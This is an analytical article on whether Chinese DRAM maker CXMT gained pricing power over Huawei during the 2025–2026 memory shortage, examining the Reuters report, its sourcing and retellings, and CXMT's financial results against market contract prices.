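# CXMT's pricing power over Huawei in memory chips

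## CXMT, Huawei and the memory shortage

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of phones, computers and servers. Huawei makes all three and also designs AI processors, so it needs a lot of memory. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that CXMT had for months been raising the prices it charged Huawei and had refused Huawei's demand for relief.

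CXMT had lost money for most of its history. Its apparent gain in pricing power over Huawei came during a worldwide memory shortage, when every DRAM maker could charge more. CXMT may have some power over Huawei in particular, or it may only share an advantage that Samsung and the other makers also have.

### Kinds of memory

DRAM stores each bit of data in its own capacitor and loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash memory, which keeps its contents, is a separate product and is mostly not covered here. DRAM comes in several families. DDR, whose current standard is DDR5, goes into servers and desktop computers. LPDDR, a low-power version, goes into phones, tablets and wearable devices (Liu, 2026). LPDDR5X is a recent generation of LPDDR, and LPDDR6 is the next one.

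Some servers also use LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) describe server modules built from it that draw a third of the power of ordinary DDR modules. Data centres therefore compete with phone makers for LPDDR as well.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside an AI accelerator, a processor built to train or run AI models. The short distance and many connections between them let the memory feed data to the processor quickly. HBM is hard to make, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* puts its manufacturing cost at roughly three times that of conventional DRAM. CXMT makes very little HBM. About 99% of its 2025 revenue came from DDR and LPDDR, so a mid-2026 price dispute with Huawei was most likely about phone and server memory.

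### Contract and spot prices

Large buyers negotiate a contract price with the memory maker for a set quantity over a set period, usually a quarter. The maker quotes a price, the buyer says how much it wants, and both watch what prices others are agreeing to. Even sellers in the same position use different tactics. In the talks for the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025), SK Hynix settled quickly, Samsung held out for larger increases and Micron prolonged the negotiations.

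The spot price is the price of memory for immediate delivery on the open market, where brokers, distributors and module makers (firms that mount chips on circuit boards) trade. The *FAQ* of DRAMeXchange, a price-tracking service, estimates that only 5% to 10% of output reaches this market. The spot price is normally higher than the contract price in a shortage, but it falls below the contract price in a glut because sellers dump excess stock, sometimes at a loss. During the shortage in early March 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) found that spot prices were above contract prices and that buyers were holding back until the next quarterly talks began.

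A company that fails to get a contract often buys on the spot market instead. Published contract prices are a weaker guide to what any one company pays, because DRAMeXchange leaves out special deals between memory makers and their strategic customers. If CXMT and Huawei had such a deal, published averages would not include it.

Memory contracts have changed during the shortage. Buyers used to lock in a price for six to twelve months, and quarterly renegotiation moved it by no more than about 10%. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts as pricing power shifts back* describes shorter terms and a final bill that the maker adjusts after delivery, with the customer paying the difference if the market price has risen.

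Longer deals then returned on new terms. In July 2026, Samsung was moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung*. By December, the research firm TrendForce estimated that price caps in such agreements covered about half of all purchases, according to 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Two companies buying the same chip in the same month can therefore pay quite different prices, depending on what they signed and when.

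### CXMT

Zhu Yiming, founder of the chip designer GigaDevice, set up CXMT in 2016 with the city government of Hefei, in eastern China. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron already dominated the memory business and held decades of patents. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT's entry into the market to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents, obtained its technical documents and hired some of its engineers.

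Most of the money came from the state. Hefei's investment vehicles put up 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan and stayed invested through nearly a decade of losses. In 2024 CXMT still sold its chips for slightly less than they cost to make. It made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had an accumulated deficit of about 36.65 billion yuan. It listed on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, in July 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026).

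CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. The revenue shares below are from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). The capacity figures are estimates by Wang and colleagues, in silicon wafers (the discs chips are made on) per month.

| Maker | Share of DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Expected capacity, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
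| Samsung | 38% | 720,000 |
| SK Hynix | 29% | 595,000 |
| Micron | 21% | 385,000 |
| CXMT | 9% | 350,000 |

CXMT has nearly as many wafers as Micron but less than half the revenue. This is partly because it gets fewer bits out of each wafer and partly because its rivals sell more of the expensive server memory and HBM.

CXMT has 9% of the world market, a share that would not normally let a company dictate prices. In April 2026, *Chinese memory chips* (Xie, 2026) still described CXMT and its flash-memory counterpart YMTC as "supplementary suppliers" with limited pricing power. CXMT's position is stronger inside China. Liu notes that it is widely regarded as the only Chinese company to have mass-produced DRAM, and The Wire China reports that 97% of its 2025 revenue came from China and Hong Kong.

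CXMT's known customers include the phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion and the computer maker Lenovo. DIGITIMES's *CXMT logs first annual profit on DRAM price rebound* also lists the phone maker Honor and the data-centre customers Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ByteDance. Neither source names Huawei as a customer, so we can't tell from them how much Huawei buys.

### Huawei

Huawei needs LPDDR for its phones, DDR5 for its servers and HBM for its Ascend accelerators. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) describes one of these accelerators, the Ascend 950DT, as a card that combines an AI processor with memory and other components.

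The harm from ordinary DRAM prices is most visible in phones. Before most of the price rises, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) estimated that memory made up 15% to 20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10% to 15% in an expensive one. It placed Huawei among the manufacturers whose thin margins would force them to pass the cost on. Apple and Samsung, by contrast, could secure memory one to two years ahead.

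Huawei is also on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations that face restrictions on receiving US technology. When the Biden administration blacklisted YMTC, a potential Huawei supplier, in 2022, it cited the risk that shipments to YMTC would end up with Huawei, according to The Wire China.

Separate US controls from December 2024 restrict Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling advanced HBM into China. These controls affect every Chinese designer of AI chips, while the Entity List applies only to the companies it names. If sanctions leave Huawei more dependent on CXMT than Xiaomi or Tencent is, the more likely reason is the restrictions aimed at Huawei itself.

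### Why memory ran short

The memory market used to go through a cycle in which demand jumped, prices spiked, makers built more factories, and the new supply brought prices down again. CXMT entered the 2025 upturn with about 28 billion yuan of DRAM left over from the previous slump.

In the second half of 2025, the companies that run large data centres raised their orders sharply. In late October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM prices from 8–13% to 18–23%, and said a further revision was likely. By December, Micron expected the number of servers sold in 2025 to grow by a high-teens percentage, up from its forecast of 10% a quarter earlier. Micron told investors it could not meet its customers' demand in any part of the market.

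The three leading makers responded by moving production towards HBM and high-capacity server DDR5, which left fewer wafers for phone and PC memory. Micron gives a trade ratio of three to one between HBM and DDR5, meaning that a given amount of HBM uses the wafer capacity that would have produced three times as much DDR5, so switching to HBM reduces the total supply of memory. 박 (2026), in *화웨이도 못 깎은 D램 가격…HBM 시대가 키워준 中 CXMT*, argues that Chinese phone makers came to depend more on CXMT because the big three were supplying less phone memory, and that this improved CXMT's bargaining position.

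HBM explains less of the shortage as 2026 goes on. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, put more work on CPUs. TechInsights describes server designs moving from about one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for one, which raises demand for DDR5 and LPDDR5 too. By the second quarter, HBM was selling for about the same price as conventional DRAM despite costing three times as much to make. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from conventional DRAM grew faster. This suited CXMT, which sells almost only conventional DRAM.

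More factories would end the shortage, but they take years to build. Memory plants need cleanrooms, which are taking longer to construct, and in June 2026 Micron also blamed shortages of skilled construction workers and complicated permits for delays. Micron's first new plant in Idaho should produce wafers in mid-2027, its second should be operating by the end of 2028, and its New York site will add supply only from 2030. Counterpoint puts growth in DRAM shipments, measured in bits, at only about 4% in the third quarter of 2026. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group does not expect supply and demand to balance before late 2028.

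Some of this scarcity is deliberate, according to IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), which argues that supply "is being managed" by large makers who remember earlier gluts and are holding back expansion. That is compatible with Micron's account. Wang and colleagues assume in their model that DRAM factories run at well over 90% of capacity, which leaves little room to hold back output from existing lines, so if makers are restraining supply, they are doing it mainly by building new plants slowly. Whether or not they are, a buyer who wants more memory this quarter cannot rely on new plants to supply it.

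### Two sources of pricing power

Pricing power is a seller's ability to raise its price to a buyer without losing the sale. It can come from a shortage, which lets every seller charge all buyers more. It can also come from one buyer having no other supplier, even when other buyers have alternatives. New factories would end the pricing power that comes from a shortage, but a buyer whom other sellers cannot or will not serve would stay dependent, though on somewhat better terms.

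An outside option is what a buyer or seller can get if the deal at hand fails. In an example with invented numbers, a seller and a buyer are bargaining over one memory module. In a glut, the seller could get $300 for it from someone else and the buyer could find an equivalent for $350, so any deal falls between those prices. In a shortage, the seller could get $1,200 elsewhere and the buyer's best alternative costs $1,400, so the price has to rise to somewhere in that range.

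The price within the range depends on bargaining skill, patience and how badly each side wants the deal. If *s* is the seller's outside option, *b* the buyer's, and *a* the fraction of the gap that the seller captures, the price is *s* + *a*(*b* − *s*). An even split (*a* = ½) gives 325 dollars in the glut and 1,300 in the shortage, a fourfold rise even though neither side has become better at bargaining. Even if the seller captured the whole gap in the glut and none of it in the shortage, the price would still rise from 350 to 1,200. A steep rise alone is therefore almost no evidence that the seller has gained a hold over this particular buyer.

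If sanctions keep other makers from selling to this buyer at 1,400, and its best alternative is to pay 1,700 through brokers, the most the seller can charge rises from 1,400 to 1,700. The lowest price the seller would accept stays the same.

| Invented case | Seller's floor | Buyer's ceiling | Price at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glut | $300 | $350 | $325 |
| Shortage | $1,200 | $1,400 | $1,300 |
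| Shortage, buyer shut out by other makers | $1,200 | $1,700 | $1,450 |

The $150 difference between the last two prices is the part due to the seller's pricing power over the buyer. A seller that wants to keep an important customer, or to please its government, could still charge $1,300.

Something like the case in the last row has happened to real companies. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025) found that during the shortage of late 2025, some memory makers favoured strategic clients and cut off certain others, who then had to rely on more expensive modules. A buyer also always has the outside option of doing without. Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese phone brands delayed launches or reduced specifications when they could not get enough memory. If a phone would lose money with memory at 1,400 dollars, the real ceiling is lower than that.

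The evidence on CXMT and Huawei can answer three questions. One is whether Huawei kept buying at the higher price after CXMT's refusals, or instead won a discount or took its orders elsewhere. If it kept buying at that price, this would show that CXMT had pricing power, but not which of the two sources that power came from.

Another question is whether CXMT charged more than its rivals for comparable memory. A buyer who could choose would take the cheaper module, so a CXMT price above Samsung's would suggest that CXMT's customers could not get enough from Samsung. That might be true of Chinese buyers generally and have little to do with Huawei.

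The most direct way to separate the two sources of pricing power is to compare Huawei's treatment with that of CXMT's other customers. If Xiaomi or Tencent faced the same price increases and refusals, the shortage is enough to explain Huawei's treatment. If Huawei paid more than they did for the same product in the same quarter, on similar terms, CXMT probably had leverage over Huawei that it did not have over them. The terms matter because a customer that commits to five years of purchases may well get a different price from one that buys by the quarter.

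## What Reuters reported in July 2026, and on whose word

Reuters published its article on Friday 24 July 2026, three days before CXMT was due to launch an $8.6 billion share offering in Shanghai. Most of the article covers the rise of CXMT and YMTC, including their expansion plans and the argument in Washington over whether to restrict them. Only the first few paragraphs cover the quarrel with Huawei, and all of that information comes from the same two unnamed people.

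### The price dispute

The two people told Reuters that CXMT had been raising the prices it charged Huawei for months and "held firm" when Huawei demanded relief.

The "relief" Huawei wanted may have been a lower price, a smaller increase the next time, a delay or a rebate. Memory prices were rising everywhere, and almost any seller would refuse a cut in those conditions. If Huawei only asked for a smaller increase and CXMT still refused, that would be better evidence that CXMT felt secure.

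The reporters then wrote that CXMT was now "powerful enough to charge prices even Huawei can't stomach". They don't attribute this to anyone, so it is best read as their own interpretation. Taken literally, it would mean that Huawei refused to pay and CXMT lost the sale, which is not pricing power in the usual sense. The article doesn't mention any lost sale.

### The eviction of SiCarrier's engineers

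In June, according to the same two people, CXMT told a group of engineers without warning to pack their tools and immediately leave its main research and development zone in Hefei. The engineers had been helping to maintain equipment in the cleanrooms. They worked for SiCarrier, a Chinese company that makes equipment for chip factories, including machines that deposit thin films on wafers, etch patterns into them and inspect the results.

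Reuters describes SiCarrier as having "deep strategic ties to Huawei" but does not explain what they are. SiCarrier's engineers were not Huawei employees, and Reuters does not claim that they were working at CXMT on Huawei's behalf. Reuters also does not report how much of CXMT's equipment comes from SiCarrier, so we can't tell how much CXMT put at risk by sending the engineers away.

By late July CXMT had still not let the engineers back into the research zone, though "the companies still do business". The sentence before that phrase mentions CXMT, Huawei and SiCarrier, so the phrase could refer to any two of them. It most naturally refers to CXMT and SiCarrier, since the rest of the sentence is about the engineers. If it also covers Huawei, it is the only sign in the article that Huawei kept buying from CXMT.

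The link between the eviction and the price dispute is less certain than the eviction itself. The two people passed on the conclusion of SiCarrier's executives that the confrontation resulted from a power struggle between CXMT and Huawei. The executives would have known how CXMT treated their engineers, and they may have heard about the price talks from Huawei. But they were not in a position to know why CXMT's managers decided on the eviction, and the article does not report that CXMT gave them a reason. The reporters nevertheless treat the link as fact when they write that the standoff "came to a head" on the factory floor, and they attribute it to SiCarrier only three sentences later.

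The executives' explanation is plausible because the eviction came during the months of price increases and let CXMT put pressure on a company close to Huawei. But CXMT had already refused Huawei's demand, so it did not need the eviction to win the argument over prices, and removing maintenance engineers from its own research zone could slow its work. The eviction would make more sense as a bargaining move if CXMT feared that Huawei might use SiCarrier's access or services against it, but the article contains no evidence of such a threat.

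CXMT could also have had reasons unrelated to price for keeping Huawei's partners out of its research zone. A memory maker develops its next manufacturing processes in such a zone, and an engineer who services the machines there can learn a good deal about those processes. Huawei was also becoming a possible competitor. On 13 July, the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported in *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) that Huawei had joined the state-backed company SwaySure in starting a DRAM factory project in Shenzhen. If CXMT knew of the plan in June, it had a reason to keep Huawei's partners away from its research.

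US policy is another possible reason. A US interagency committee had approved CXMT for the Entity List in 2025, but officials had held off on adding it. A company hoping to stay off that list might not want engineers with ties to Huawei in its most sensitive building. Both this explanation and the SwaySure one are speculation. The SiCarrier executives were also guessing at CXMT's motives, though their guess was better informed.

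### How many people stand behind each claim

Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people for the article, including executives, engineers, suppliers and US officials. It also reviewed 50 Chinese government policy documents and company disclosures. The number of sources varies widely by claim.

| Claim | People behind it |
|---|---|
| CXMT raised Huawei's prices for months and refused relief | 2 |
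| CXMT ordered SiCarrier's engineers out in June and has not let them back | The same 2 |
| The price dispute led to the eviction | SiCarrier executives, as relayed by the same 2 |
| CXMT and YMTC pick their clients and dictate prices | 4 |
| Chinese memory is no longer the cheap alternative | 6 |
| CXMT charged more than Samsung for a comparable server module | 2 of those 6 |

These numbers can't be added up, because some of the same people may be sources for several claims. The documents can support statements about industrial policy or CXMT's revenue, but they don't help much with the Huawei dispute, because the article cites no contract, invoice or letter that records what Huawei paid or what CXMT told it.

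CXMT, Huawei and SiCarrier did not respond to questions about the incident, and neither CXMT nor YMTC responded to questions about their pricing. Their silence is weak evidence either way. CXMT was days away from its share offering, when companies tend to say little in public. It might have wanted to deny a false story about a fight with a large customer, but it might also have been happy for investors to read that it could stand up to Huawei.

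Anonymous sources are most useful for events they saw or took part in. Two people close to SiCarrier could easily know that CXMT had sent its engineers home, and they would be unlikely to invent this, since staff at several companies could contradict it. Anonymous sources are less useful for a private price negotiation, unless they work for the buyer or the seller. Reuters calls its two sources "familiar with the matter" and does not reveal where they work. At least one of them probably had good access to SiCarrier, since they knew what its executives had concluded. If both heard about the price dispute from the same executives, they count as only one source for it.

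The broader claims make the story about Huawei more believable, but they also make Huawei look less exceptional. If CXMT was dictating prices to its customers in general, as four people said, a concession to Huawei would have been surprising. Several Chinese companies also complained to the industry ministry about price increases by CXMT and YMTC, according to two people who declined to name the companies.

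### What the article leaves out

The article does not identify the type of memory Huawei was buying. Phone and server memory can have different prices, and Huawei may have different alternatives for each.

The Reuters report gives no figure for the increases and no starting date beyond "for months", so readers cannot compare Huawei's prices with the market's. As a hypothetical example, if CXMT raised Huawei's price by 60% while the contract price for the same product rose by 80%, Huawei would have good reason to complain and it would be true that CXMT had refused relief, yet Huawei would still have got a better deal than most buyers. If the contract price had risen by only 30%, the same increase would suggest that CXMT was treating Huawei unusually badly.

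The article also doesn't give the quantities or say whether Huawei cut its orders. Nor does it say whether Huawei had a long-term agreement with CXMT or negotiated each quarter.

The Reuters article supports the claim that CXMT raised its prices and refused to back down. It also describes CXMT's large supply deals with Tencent and ByteDance, but it doesn't compare their prices with Huawei's, so it leaves open whether Huawei fared worse than other customers.

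### How other outlets retold the story

Within days, several outlets made a stronger claim than Reuters had. The phrase "pricing power over Huawei" comes from a headline in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, *China's CXMT gains pricing power over Huawei, report says* (2026), published the same day. Reuters wrote about the pricing power of CXMT and YMTC in general and did not use that phrase about Huawei. Readers could easily conclude from the headline that CXMT has particular leverage over Huawei, which the Reuters report does not establish.

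The News International also left out that SiCarrier's executives had inferred the link between the eviction and the price dispute, and wrote only that tensions "came to a head" when CXMT ordered the engineers out. It cited four sources for the claim that the Chinese makers sometimes charge more than Samsung and SK Hynix. Reuters cited those four people in the sentence before that claim, and its only specific example came from two people.

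In South Korea, 박 reported the demand for relief as a demand that CXMT cut its DRAM prices, under a headline saying that even Huawei could not bring the price down. "Relief" may have meant a price cut, but Huawei may only have wanted prices to rise more slowly during the shortage.

The headline of DIGITIMES's *硬槓華為、報價超車三星 中國記憶體雙雄翻轉產業秩序* (2026) credits both Chinese makers with defying Huawei and quoting higher prices than Samsung. The original report describes a dispute between Huawei and CXMT only, and doesn't mention YMTC refusing Huawei anything. Digital Citizen's *CXMT Reportedly Removed Huawei-Linked Engineers From Its R&D Facility* more carefully places the removal "amid" a pricing dispute, which suggests a connection without asserting that one caused the other.

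None of these versions adds its own source on the dispute. All four repeat what the same two people said, so a reader who saw them all could wrongly think that several newsrooms had confirmed the story.

### Later accounts

Some accounts from August and September 2026 contain new claims, but their sourcing is worse. On 6 August, *华为小米长协锁产能！长鑫：产品不低于甚至高于三星和SK海力士* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技, cited unnamed supply-chain contacts in reporting that Huawei, Xiaomi and other leading Chinese companies had long ago locked in most of CXMT's capacity through long-term contracts. This can be consistent with months of price increases, because a long-term contract can guarantee a quantity and leave the price to be renegotiated. Huawei could then be sure of getting its memory and still pay more each quarter. If Huawei did have such a contract, it was more worried about the price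 of its memory than about running out.

The next day an unsigned commentary, 今日热点网's *国内领先科技企供应链主导权之争* (2026), gave a version much more favourable to CXMT. It opens with the news of 24 July and names no companies, but refers to a Hefei memory maker and a leading Shenzhen technology company. It agrees that the memory maker raised its prices several times in 2026, and justifies this by the high cost and risk of developing DRAM. It gives a different reason for the change in access for on-site staff, saying that the Shenzhen company had used its influence over an equipment supplier to reach into the memory maker's production and had come too close to its technical secrets.

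The commentary also alleges that an unnamed company took a domestic quarrel to Reuters after a chip factory refused its demand for exclusive custom products, and that the company arranged for two different sources to back each other up. The commentary offers no evidence and reads like advocacy for the memory maker. The allegation deserves little weight, but the Reuters story does depend on two people, whose accounts corroborate each other only if they are independent.

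WinFuture's *Huawei & Speicherhersteller CXMT* (2026) gave a more detailed rival explanation on 9 September. The German technology site relayed reports from China and Taiwan, which it treats as industry rumour, that Huawei and CXMT had worked together on equipment for testing a CXMT subsidiary's products. Huawei allegedly copied the test data and passed it to Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory maker, in which Huawei is said to hold a stake. When CXMT found out, its senior managers reportedly confronted Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, and CXMT stopped giving Huawei discounts on memory.

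WinFuture's article supports the claims that Huawei was paying more and that relations had turned bad, but it does not mention SiCarrier or the June eviction. If the alleged copying took place before June, it would have given CXMT a reason to keep engineers with ties to Huawei out of its research zone.

The details warrant caution. WinFuture wrote that Huawei would lose its discounts on both DRAM and flash memory from CXMT, but almost all of CXMT's revenue comes from DRAM. WinFuture also reported that Huawei had been buying about 60% of CXMT's output. CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.5 billion, so at average prices Huawei would have spent about $4.5 billion on CXMT memory in three months, while ByteDance's deal is worth a little over $7 billion across five years. A discount would lower Huawei's bill, but it would have to be enormous to make 60% look likely when CXMT has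 so many other large customers.

If the claim about discounts is right, CXMT would have been returning Huawei to the ordinary price, and Huawei's price could have risen faster than other customers' without ever exceeding theirs. Neither Reuters nor WinFuture gives Huawei's price before or after the increases, and both figures would be needed to distinguish the end of a discount from a penalty that only Huawei had to pay.

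## CXMT's accounts and the market price of memory

CXMT does not publish prices by customer, so its accounts do not show what Huawei paid, but they can be used to estimate how fast its average price rose. As far as the public figures show, it rose at about the same rate as the prices reported in surveys of DRAM makers in general. A much faster rise would have meant that CXMT was extracting more from its customers than other makers were from theirs.

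### Revenue and profit by quarter

CXMT publishes some results as totals for the year so far, so several entries in this table come from subtracting one period's total from another's. Amounts are in billions of yuan. A billion yuan was worth about $150 million in the third quarter of 2026.

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 29.7 | 50.8 | 99.5 | 118.7 |
| Gross margin | – | about 79% | 87.59% | 89.53% |
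| Total net profit | – | 33.0 | about 74.5 | – |
| Profit attributable to CXMT's shareholders | 7.2 | 24.8 | 52.8 | 53.4–54.9 |

The 2025 figure is the least direct. CXMT's listing announcement (2026) gives revenue of 61.8 billion yuan for 2025. Its second written reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025) gives 32.1 billion for the first nine months, which leaves 29.7 billion for the last quarter.

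Press reports give different figures for CXMT's first-quarter profit because they use two measures. Liu, in *CXMT’s blowout earnings outlook fuels rally in Chinese memory chip stocks*, reported the total, 33.0 billion yuan. 王 (2026), in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*, reported 24.8 billion, which excludes the part that belongs to outside owners of CXMT's subsidiaries. CXMT holds about 31% of one important subsidiary and 32% of another, but controls both through voting agreements with other shareholders. It therefore counts all of their revenue as its own, while less than a third of their profit goes to its shareholders.

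TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) reported that CXMT had revenue of 150.3 billion yuan and a profit of 77.6 billion in the first half. CCPIT's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026) identifies the profit figure as attributable profit, so subtracting the first quarter's total profit from it would give 44.6 billion for the second quarter, about 8 billion too low.

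The third-quarter revenue and margin come from 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. The profit range is based on a preliminary nine-month figure of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan in Business Standard's *China's CXMT swings to profit* (2026). Attributable profit hardly grew in that quarter, although gross profit rose by about 19 billion yuan. Part-owned subsidiaries may have earned a larger share of the profit, or taxes and other expenses may have risen. Either way, attributable profit is a poor indicator of CXMT's prices, and revenue and gross margin are more useful.

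CXMT did not foresee how large these numbers would be. In December 2025, in its first written reply to the exchange (2025), it calculated that it would make no profit in 2026 if its average price was 10% below plan and shipments were as planned. In May 2026 it forecast first-half revenue of 110 to 120 billion yuan. It had booked 50.8 billion in the first quarter, so it was expecting 59 to 69 billion in the second. It took in 99.5 billion. Companies about to list tend to forecast cautiously, and CXMT may have prepared the numbers some weeks before it published them. Still, a gap of at least 30 billion yuan suggests that much of the increase came late in the quarter, around when Huawei, according to Reuters, was asking for relief.

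### Listing, products and customers

CXMT set its offer price at 8.66 yuan a share and took subscriptions on 16 July. The offering notice in the China Securities Journal (2026) put the expected proceeds at 57.9 billion yuan, almost twice the 29.5 billion CXMT needed for its planned projects. On 27 July, the first day of trading, the shares closed at 49 yuan, which valued the company at about 3.28 trillion yuan and briefly made it the most valuable on China's domestic stock exchanges, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Lists on the STAR Market* (2026).

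Reuters published its article after CXMT had set the offer price and taken subscriptions. A report of CXMT standing up to Huawei could therefore have helped the shares on their first day, but it could not have raised the offer price. The first-day jump does not show how investors viewed the dispute, because the shares had no market price before that day.

LPDDR, the memory used in phones, brought in 65.86% of CXMT's main business revenue in the first half of 2026, and DDR brought in 31.60%. Huawei needs both types, and a dispute over phone memory would involve CXMT's largest line of business.

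The filings give less detail about CXMT's customers. In its second reply, CXMT names the same nine leading customers as the press reports, and Huawei is not among them. Elsewhere in the replies, CXMT identifies customers only by letter. "Customer C", for instance, sharply increased its direct purchases in the first half of 2025.

Huawei could be a large user of CXMT's memory without appearing on the list, because CXMT sells mostly through distributors. They accounted for 85.91% of its main business revenue in 2024 and 73.21% in the first half of 2025. Samsung made 50% and 32% of its sales through indirect channels in the same periods. Most of CXMT's five largest customers were distributors, and about 70% of what it sold through distributors in the first half of 2025 ended up in mobile devices, mainly phones.

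CXMT told the exchange that distributors generally pay before delivery, while direct customers get credit. It also said that some end customers ask to buy through a particular distributor. A company like Huawei could negotiate a price with CXMT and still have a distributor handle the order and payment. CXMT's accounts would then record what the distributor paid, and Huawei's bill could also include the distributor's fee.

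### Contract prices and CXMT's growth

TrendForce found that DRAM contract prices rose by 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026 and forecast a further 58% to 63% for the second, according to the newsletter chippub. For the third quarter, TrendForce forecast an increase of 13% to 18%, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review*.

Each of these figures compares a quarter with the one before it. Only the first is in doubt, because the AI-written summary attached to Caixin's *Memory Shortage Works Out for Chinese Chipmaker CXMT* (2026) describes the rise of 93% to 98% as year on year. That is very probably a mistake. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose by 81% in that quarter alone, when makers could add little output, so prices must have nearly doubled. A separate Chinese price tracker, CFM, found quarterly increases of 80% to 120% for server memory, according to GMT8 Press'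 *CFM releases the latest server DDR5 memory prices* (2026).

Compounded, the three quarterly increases put the third-quarter price at about 3.4 to 3.8 times the price in the last quarter of 2025 (1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 at the low end of the ranges, 1.98 × 1.63 × 1.18 at the high end). The midpoints give about 3.6 times.

CXMT's revenue rose from 29.7 to 118.7 billion yuan over the same three quarters, a factor of 4.0. If it had sold the same chips in the same quantities and its prices had followed the midpoints of the ranges, revenue would have reached about 108 billion. By this estimate, higher prices account for about 88% of the increase, or 82% at the low ends of the ranges and 94% at the high ends. The rest would come from larger shipments and a shift toward more expensive products.

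The estimate is imprecise for several reasons. The surveys cover DRAM generally, while two-thirds of CXMT's revenue comes from LPDDR, whose price may have moved differently. CXMT also planned to sell more DDR5 and LPDDR5X in 2026 and less of the older generations, which would raise its average price even if no product became more expensive. The second and third figures are forecasts, and TrendForce's prices are in dollars while CXMT's accounts are in yuan. None of these is likely to change the finding that price accounted for most of the increase.

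The match is worse within individual quarters:

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in DRAM contract prices | 93–98% | 58–63% (forecast) | 13–18% (forecast) |
| Rise in CXMT's revenue | 71% | 96% | 19% |

In the first quarter CXMT's revenue rose by less than the market price did. Either it shipped less than in the quarter before, or its average price lagged behind the market, perhaps because it was still delivering orders at prices agreed earlier. If its prices lagged and then caught up in the second quarter, customers would have seen them rise faster than the market price that spring, but would have ended the spring paying no more than the market price. That would fit Reuters's account of months of increases, but the increases would have applied to CXMT's customers generally.

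### CXMT's average price

Gross margins allow a closer check on the second and third quarters. The cost of goods sold, which is revenue multiplied by one minus the gross margin, was about 10.5 billion yuan in the first quarter, 12.3 billion in the second and 12.4 billion in the third.

*Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, attributed the third-quarter results partly to falling costs per unit. If the cost per chip was also steady or falling in the second quarter, shipments must have grown at least as fast as total cost, or by at least about 17%. Revenue rose by a factor of 1.96, so the average price rose by a factor of at most 1.96 ÷ 1.17, or about 1.67.

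The same steps for the third quarter give a price increase of at most about 19%:

| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in CXMT's average price that fits its accounts | about 67% | about 19% |
| TrendForce's forecast for the market | 58–63% | 13–18% |

The upper limits are only slightly above the forecasts, and the true increases were lower if unit costs fell. The limits are rough, because a large shift towards products that cost more or less to make would change them. They still make it unlikely that CXMT raised prices across its whole customer base much faster than the market.

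CXMT's prices also followed the market before the shortage. Its average selling price fell 43.54% in 2023, when the market price measured by the research firm Omdia fell 40.16%. In 2024, CXMT's price rose 55.08% and the market price rose 60.66%.

Worldwide revenue figures lead to a similar conclusion. TrendForce put DRAM revenue at $97 billion in the first quarter of 2026, after the 81% rise, which implies about $54 billion in the quarter before. Counterpoint put it at about $200 billion in the third quarter. Over those three quarters, the market therefore grew to about 3.7 times its earlier size, while CXMT grew to 4.0 times. The comparison mixes two research firms' methods, but CXMT clearly did not outgrow its rivals by much.

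CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from below 1% in 2023 to 4% in the second quarter of 2025, 8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10% in the second, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *China's CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (Park, 2026). CXMT's revenue rose by another 19% in the third quarter, but its share slipped to 9% because the other makers' combined sales grew faster. SK Hynix's DRAM revenue rose by more than 40% that quarter. Counterpoint expects that CXMT could lose more share as its rivals sell more HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.

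Shipments rose by only about 4%, and Counterpoint described the boom as driven by price. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte, in the third quarter of 2026. That was about twice the highest price from 2015 to 2025, when DRAM ranged from $1.78 to $7.89 per gigabyte, according to Omdia data in CXMT's listing announcement. The two firms may not count exactly the same products. Huawei was asking for relief when buyers, according to Counterpoint analyst Choi Jeong-gu, were concentrating more on securing supply than on negotiating the price.

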